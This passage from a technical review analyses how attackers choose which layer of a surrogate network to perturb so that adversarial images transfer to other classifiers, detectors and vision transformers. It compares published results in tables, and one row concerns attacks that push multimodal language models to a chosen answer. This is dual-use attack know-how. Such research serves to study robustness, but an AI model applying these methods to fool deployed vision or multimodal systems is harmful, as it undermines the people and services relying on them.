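In a comparison of different ranks, the layers ranked first, third and fifth by agreement with the global gradient beat the top three. A set of layers therefore needs variety as well as agreement. The comparison used four open models that are also targets in the main experiments, so the choice of ranks may have benefited from access to them. It did not include the commercial models.

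### Scoring layers on spare models

The simple alternative is to test several layers on models the attacker does have. Jia and colleagues scored three layers of each surrogate on two classifiers and two detectors, then used the middle layer against Google's cloud services. They chose the layer without testing on those services, so the damage to them is a realistic measure of what an attacker could achieve.

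Their figures also allow a small test of the method, treating each of the four models in turn as the unseen target. The attacker might have only spare models of the other task, such as two classifiers when the target is a detector, or might have one spare model of the same task. The table compares these cases with picking a layer at random and with always attacking the middle one. It gives the loss in points of accuracy or mAP relative to the best of the three layers.

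| How the attacker chooses | Best layer chosen | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 time in 3 | 8.4 |
| On two spare models of the other task | 3 of 8 | 3.4 |
| On one spare model of the same task | 6 of 8 | 3.6 |
| Always the middle layer | 5 of 8 | 2.2 |

Choosing the layer with spare models from another task worked much better than chance, but the errors were systematic. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the middle layer worked best against the classifiers and the deep layer worked best against the detectors, so each pair of models pointed to the wrong layer for the other task. The largest loss was 9.0 mAP, on RetinaNet.

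Testing on a spare detector identified the best layer for attacking the other detector with both surrogates. Spare classifiers were less reliable. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the shallow layer was best against DenseNet, but using it against Inception-v3 would have left accuracy 23.8 points higher than the middle layer did. That single mistake accounts for most of the average loss in the third row. An attacker can reduce this risk by testing on several models and avoiding any layer that does well on one but very badly on another.

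Always attacking the middle layer did best, but this comparison favours it, because Jia and colleagues recommended middle layers after seeing the same results. With only three layers and four models, the differences between the last three rows are also too small to rank the methods.

Inkawhich and colleagues' results are more encouraging for targets that do the same task as the surrogate, because one spare classifier would have been enough to find their best layers on CIFAR-10.

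### Comparing the rules

| Rule | What it measures | What the attacker needs | Transfer tested | Cost of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance peak (Huang and colleagues) | How much refinement enlarges the disturbance at each layer | One surrogate and a starting attack | Cross-model, between CIFAR-10 classifiers | About 1 point with I-FGSM, up to 7 with Carlini–Wagner |
| Standard deviation (Lu and colleagues) | Fall in the spread of activations | One surrogate | Cross-task, with VGG-16 only | Not measured for the rule; the middle layer of ResNet-152 cost 9 mAP on one detector |
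| Downstream Transfer Attack (Zheng and colleagues) | Similarity of clean and perturbed tokens | The pretrained network behind the target, and a threshold | To fine-tuned copies, mostly classifiers | About 23 points for a layer-8 attack on MAE |
| Adaptive layer selection (Wang and colleagues) | Agreement between a layer's gradient and the global one | Several encoders and a picture to imitate | To multimodal language models, with a chosen answer | Unknown; removing the selection cost 18.6 points |
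| Spare models (Jia and colleagues) | Damage to other models | Spare models, preferably for several tasks | Cross-model and cross-task | Up to 9 points with spares of the other task, up to 24 with one of the same task |

The figures in the last column come from different attacks and measures, so they can't show which rule is best. The papers also don't test their rules against one another. An attacker could combine some of the rules, for example by using the disturbance peaks to pick two or three candidate layers and then scoring only those on spare models. This would need fewer tests than a full sweep, and the spare models might expose a layer that is easy to disturb in the surrogate but does little harm to other models when attacked.

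## Whether a good depth carries over between surrogate networks

A good layer to attack in one network may not be at the same relative depth in another, because networks differ greatly in how many layers they have and where those layers sit. The halfway point of one may correspond to the first quarter of another. Advice such as "attack the middle" assumes that a good depth does carry over, which would let an attacker skip the search in each new network.

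### The layers that attackers chose

The table lists the layers used in the main cross-domain and cross-task attacks. The last three columns follow from the networks' standard designs. Map size is the width and height of the feature map for a picture 224 pixels wide, or 299 for Inception-v3. The widest patch is the largest part of the picture that can affect one activation.

| Surrogate | Attacked layer | Used by | Relative depth | Map size | Widest patch |
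|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | conv3-3 | Lu and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, Naseer and colleagues | 7 of 13 convolutional layers (54%) | 56×56 | 40 pixels |
| VGG-16 | Third pooling layer | Zhang and colleagues | 7 of 13 convolutional layers (54%) | 28×28 | 44 pixels |
| VGG-19 | Third pooling layer | Zhang and colleagues | 8 of 16 convolutional layers (50%) | 28×28 | 52 pixels |
| ResNet-152 | conv3_8 | Lu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues | 11 of 50 residual blocks (22%) | 28×28 | 155 pixels |
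| DenseNet-169 | Dense block 2 | Zhang and colleagues | 18 of 82 dense layers (22%) | 28×28 | Whole picture |
| Inception-v3 | End of group A | Lu and colleagues | 3 of 11 inception modules (27%) | 35×35 | 127 pixels |

Lu and colleagues describe the layers they attack in VGG-16, ResNet-152 and Inception-v3 as middle layers, but only the one in VGG-16 is near the halfway point. ResNet-152 has four stages of 3, 8, 36 and 3 blocks. The layer they attack, conv3_8, is at the end of the second stage, so its depth is (3 + 8)/50, or 22%. VGG-16's depth of 54% would correspond to the 27th block of ResNet-152, conv4_16, which is 16 blocks later.

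The mismatch arises because designers made these networks deeper mainly by adding layers to the later stages. ResNet-152 has 36 of its 50 blocks in the third stage. A residual block also adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, so these 36 blocks may change the features less than 36 ordinary layers would. Relative depth still counts each block as equal to a whole layer of VGG-16.

### Map size instead of depth

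The map sizes agree much better. VGG-16's third pooling layer, ResNet-152's conv3_8 and DenseNet-169's dense block 2 all produce 28×28 maps, because each network has halved the picture's width and height three times by that point (224/2³ = 28). Inception-v3's Group A also comes after three halvings, but its map is 35×35 because the input picture is larger and some early convolutions trim its edges.

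A good spatial resolution may therefore carry over between convolutional surrogates better than a good relative depth does. If so, "attack the middle" would be reasonable advice for an attacker who counts stages instead of layers. The middle stage is called "conv3" in both VGG-16 and ResNet-152.

The idea that a good depth carries over between surrogates is inferred from the layers attackers chose. It has not been tested, and the evidence for it is thin. Lu and colleagues compared layers only in VGG-16 and chose the layers for the other two networks by analogy. Zhang and colleagues compared layers in four surrogates, but two of those are VGGs, so they covered only three different designs. The later stages of these designs end in only about four map sizes. If each design's best size were random, all three would agree about one time in 16.

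The choice of layer also differs within VGG-16. Lu and colleagues attacked conv3-3 before pooling, where the feature map is still 56×56. The pooling layer has no weights, so the positions before and after it are close together in the network, but pooling halves the map's width and height.

The best map size also changes with the target. In ResNet-152, Zhang and colleagues found that a 56×56 layer worked better against coarse-grained classifiers and a 7×7 layer worked better against ImageNet classifiers. So the best size might carry over between surrogates, but only for the same kind of target.

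Finally, layers with equal map sizes can respond to different amounts of the picture. An activation at VGG-16's third pooling layer depends on a patch at most 44 pixels wide, while one at the end of DenseNet-169's second block can depend on the whole picture. These figures exaggerate the difference, since pixels near the centre of a patch usually have the most influence. But if an attack works by matching the size of the patterns a layer detects, equal map sizes don't guarantee that the same pattern will suit both networks.

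### How well a borrowed layer worked

Lu and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether a layer chosen by analogy still works. Some surrogates produce better attacks than others regardless of the loss, so the fairest comparison is with an output-loss attack on the same surrogate. The table gives the mean mAP over five detectors and two datasets after 100 steps of each attack. A lower mAP means a stronger attack.

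| Surrogate | Dispersion reduction | TI-DIM | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (layer swept) | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-152 (layer borrowed) | 11.1 | 13.7 | 2.6 |
| Inception-v3 (layer borrowed) | 17.5 | 18.6 | 1.1 |

The borrowed layer in ResNet-152 did as well against this benchmark as the swept layer in VGG-16, although it was at less than half the relative depth. Inception-v3 gave a much weaker attack, but most of that weakness seems to come from the surrogate, since TI-DIM was also weak there.

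A layer chosen on one surrogate network can work well on another without being the best one there. In Jia and colleagues' comparison, the best layer for attacking detectors was conv3-3 in VGG-16, at 54% depth, but in ResNet-152 it was the deepest layer, which has a 7×7 map. Choosing the ResNet-152 layer by matching conv3-3's map size would have misled an attacker in this case. Matching its 54% depth might not have helped either, because the comparison included no ResNet-152 layer between 22% depth and the end.

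### The best layers between classifiers

Huang and colleagues report the best layer in each of four CIFAR-10 surrogates for attacking other classifiers trained on the same data. They number the candidate layers from zero. The table covers four of their starting attacks and leaves out FGSM, whose single step changed which layer was best even within ResNet18. It measures depth in residual blocks, dense layers or inception modules, and gives feature map sizes for CIFAR-10's 32×32-pixel images.

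| Surrogate | Starting attack | Best index | Depth | Map size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (0–6) | All four | 4 | 75% | 8×8 |
| SENet18 (0–6) | All four, except two targets with DeepFool | 4 | 75% | 8×8 |
| DenseNet121 (0–9) | All four, except one target with DeepFool | 6 | 72% | 4×4 |
| GoogLeNet (0–12) | I-FGSM, MI-FGSM | 3 | 22% | 16×16 |
| GoogLeNet (0–12) | Carlini–Wagner | 7, 8 or 9, by target | 67–89% | 16×16 or 8×8 |
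| GoogLeNet (0–12) | DeepFool | 9 | 89% | 8×8 |

In the three DeepFool exceptions, the next layer was better by at most 0.4 points, so they hardly matter.

Relative depth looks far more reliable here, with the best layers of the first three surrogates between 72% and 75% of the way through. But this isn't evidence for depth over resolution, because the two are hard to separate in these networks. ResNet18 and SENet18 have four stages of two blocks each, so three-quarters of the way through is also the end of the third stage. DenseNet121's best layer is the transition after its third dense block. Its input is an 8×8 map, the same resolution as the best layers in the other two, which it shrinks to 4×4.

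The same ambiguity affects the feature distribution attack by Inkawhich and colleagues. Its best ImageNet layers are at 75% depth in ResNet-50 and 72% in DenseNet-121, and both produce 14×14 maps.

These results also rule out 28×28 feature maps as a universal target. By its third stage, a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 has halved the image's width and height only twice, from 32 pixels to 8, while the ImageNet version has halved them four times, from 224 to 14. An attacker moving between the two versions would have to choose whether to match the stage, the map size or the number of halvings.

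GoogLeNet fits no rule about depth. When the attack started from I-FGSM or its momentum version, the best layer was index 3, a pooling layer after the second of nine inception modules. When it started from DeepFool, the best layer was index 9, after the eighth module. Index 9 was also nearly as good as index 3 with I-FGSM, so GoogLeNet seems to have two good layers that are far apart.

The two good layers may actually be neighbours. Huang and colleagues list one max-pooling layer for GoogLeNet, between the second and third modules, but the standard design pools again between the seventh and eighth. If their code uses the same pooling module in both places, a recording of its output could have captured the second use, immediately before the layer at index 9. Checking their released code should settle this.

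The Inception-v3 result is harder to explain. The layer Huang and colleagues labelled optimal on ImageNet, Conv2d_4a_3x3, comes before the first inception module and produces a 71×71 map, five times as wide as the best maps in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. It is even earlier than the layer Lu and colleagues attacked in the same network, although their targets were detectors and segmentation models. The expectation that same-task targets require a late layer is therefore wrong for Inception-v3.

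### How to separate depth from resolution

ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 would make a good test because they differ only in the 17 extra blocks that ResNet-101 has at 14×14. ResNet-50 has stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, and ResNet-101 has stages of 3, 4, 23 and 3. The last 28×28 block is the seventh in both networks, which is 44% of the way through ResNet-50 and 21% of the way through ResNet-101.

Suppose the seventh block is the best one to attack in a sweep of ResNet-50. If the best resolution carries over to ResNet-101, the seventh block should also be best there. If the best relative depth carries over, it should be about the 14th block, well inside the 14×14 stage. The two sweeps would need the same loss, training data and targets, and should test every block near both predictions, because testing only the ends of stages would favour the resolution prediction.

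A second experiment could change the resolution of the feature maps while keeping the network's depth fixed. Designers of segmentation models often remove a downsampling step, which keeps the later maps larger, and dilate the later filters to compensate. Attacking each layer of a classifier in turn, before and after this change, would show whether the best layer to attack shifts with map size.

### Transformers have no shrinking map

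A plain vision transformer doesn't offer this choice because its resolution is the same at every layer. With 16-pixel patches, it divides a 224-pixel image into a 14×14 grid and keeps one token per patch throughout. An attacker who moves from a convolutional surrogate to a transformer can therefore only use relative depth to choose the layer.

Relative depth is a poor guide to which layer to attack in a different surrogate. In a 12-layer transformer, the 54% depth from VGG-16 corresponds to layer 6 or 7, and the 22% depth from ResNet-152 to layer 3. In the DINOv2 sweep from *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacking the patch tokens at layer 3 did far more damage than attacking them at layer 6, and attacking the last layer worked better than either. The order might differ for a target that doesn't share the surrogate's encoder.

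Transformers differ in resolution because developers choose different patch sizes. The attack on multimodal language models by Wang and colleagues uses CLIP encoders with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels, and ranks each encoder's layers by gradient agreement instead of assuming a common depth. All seven recent attacks they compare it with match only the final layer, so this line of work has mostly not examined depth. CLIP's ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 both have 12 layers, so attacking each layer of both in turn would show whether the best layer moves when the grid shrinks from 14×14 to 7×7.

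### Whether pretraining moves the best layer

The available results for transformer surrogates come from different attacks and very different targets. All the encoders in the table have 12 layers, except in the last row, where the number of layers varies.

| Surrogate's pretraining | Layer | Basis | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (AugReg) | Middle | Best in comparison by Zheng and colleagues | Fine-tuned copies |
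| DINO | Middle | Best in comparison by Zheng and colleagues | Fine-tuned copies |
| MAE | First | Best in comparison by Zheng and colleagues | Fine-tuned copies |
| DINOv2 | 11 and 12 | Best in the 12-layer sweep | Frozen copies with new heads |
| DINO and MAE | Next to last | Chosen for a generative attack | Separately trained classifiers |
| CLIP and others | Last | Slightly better in preliminary tests of *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* | Mostly models that use the attacked encoder |

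Zheng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that pretraining matters, because they compared three encoders of the same size using one loss. The generative attack in the fifth row seems to conflict with their results, since it uses the same depth for DINO and MAE.

For that attack, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, trained a generator as Zhang and colleagues did, but changed which features it disrupts. A transformer layer computes three lists of numbers from each incoming token: a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to decide how much each patch should draw on the others, then mixes the values accordingly. At layer l, the query and key for patch i are:

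q_i = W_q t_i and k_i = W_k t_i

where t_i is the token that layer l − 1 passed on, and W_q and W_k are learned weights. Wu and colleagues lower the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed keys for DINO and between clean and perturbed queries for MAE. They give more weight to patches that the class token attends to.

The choice makes it less clear which layer the attack targets. Apart from a normalisation step, keys and queries are linear functions of the previous layer's output, so attacking the keys at the next-to-last layer is close to attacking the output tokens of the layer before it, with some feature directions weighted more heavily than others.

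Wu and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photos and 12 classifiers with other architectures. The table gives its mean fooling rates and those of two earlier generative attacks trained on a supervised transformer of the same design. Higher rates mean a stronger attack.

| Surrogate and loss | Six convolutional networks | Five transformers | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, output loss (CDA) | 84.7% | 63.6% | 80.6% |
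| Supervised, feature loss (Beyond ImageNet Attack) | 34.5% | 13.2% | 40.7% |
| DINO, keys | 78.8% | 45.9% | 78.8% |
| MAE, queries | 83.4% | 48.1% | 56.6% |
| DINO and MAE together | 91.7% | 63.6% | 85.4% |

Attacks on late MAE features can transfer to other networks. Across all 12 targets, attacks on MAE had an average fooling rate of 66.4%, compared with 65.1% for attacks on DINO. However, attacks on DINO worked much better against MLP-Mixer, a network that uses neither convolutions nor attention.

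Zheng and colleagues found that MAE's first layer is best, but their targets had inherited that layer and these had not, which could explain why the results differ. The two attacks also use different features and search for the perturbation differently. Sweeping MAE's layers with one loss, against both fine-tuned copies and separately trained networks, would show which difference matters.

Combining DINO and MAE raised the average fooling rate to 79.5%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to complementary features, since DINO's training favours overall shapes and MAE's favours local texture. That may be right, but adding a second surrogate often helps however it was pretrained. Combining two DINO encoders trained from different random weights would be a useful control.

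The most striking failure is the Beyond ImageNet Attack with the supervised transformer as the surrogate. On average over the same 12 targets, its feature loss beat CDA's output loss by 6.5 points with VGG-19 and 2.7 with ResNet-152, but trailed it by 9.6 with DenseNet-169 and 49.5 with the transformer. So a feature attack that works at a middle layer of a convolutional network can fail badly when the surrogate is a transformer.

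Wu and colleagues show attention maps in which the deep layers of the supervised transformer settle into uniform patterns, while those of DINO and MAE still pick out parts of the object. This difference, rather than depth itself, could explain why late layers suit self-supervised surrogates better, but the evidence is a visual comparison. Zheng and colleagues' results with AugReg also show that supervised training doesn't make every feature attack fail.

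### Comparing disturbances between encoders

An attacker who measures the disturbance at each layer, rather than reusing a fixed depth, may still be unable to apply the same threshold to every surrogate. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, which covers 18 encoders with between 21 million and 1.1 billion parameters, reports that in some encoders the features of all pictures share a large common component. This keeps the cosine similarity between the original and attacked features high even when an attack has changed everything that distinguishes one picture from another.

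Suppose a layer has two features whose average over many pictures is (10, 0). An attack that changes one picture's features from (10, 1) to (10, −1) reverses the only feature that varies, but the cosine similarity between the two is still 0.98. Subtracting the average first gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. The paper subtracts the average before computing its loss.

The score that Zheng and colleagues use to search for vulnerable layers does not correct for the features' common component. If that component differs between DINO, MAE and a supervised encoder, or between the layers of one encoder, the same score can correspond to different amounts of damage. A threshold tuned on one surrogate may then stop the search at the wrong layer of another. Repeating the search with centred features would show how much of the apparent difference between encoders comes from the measure.
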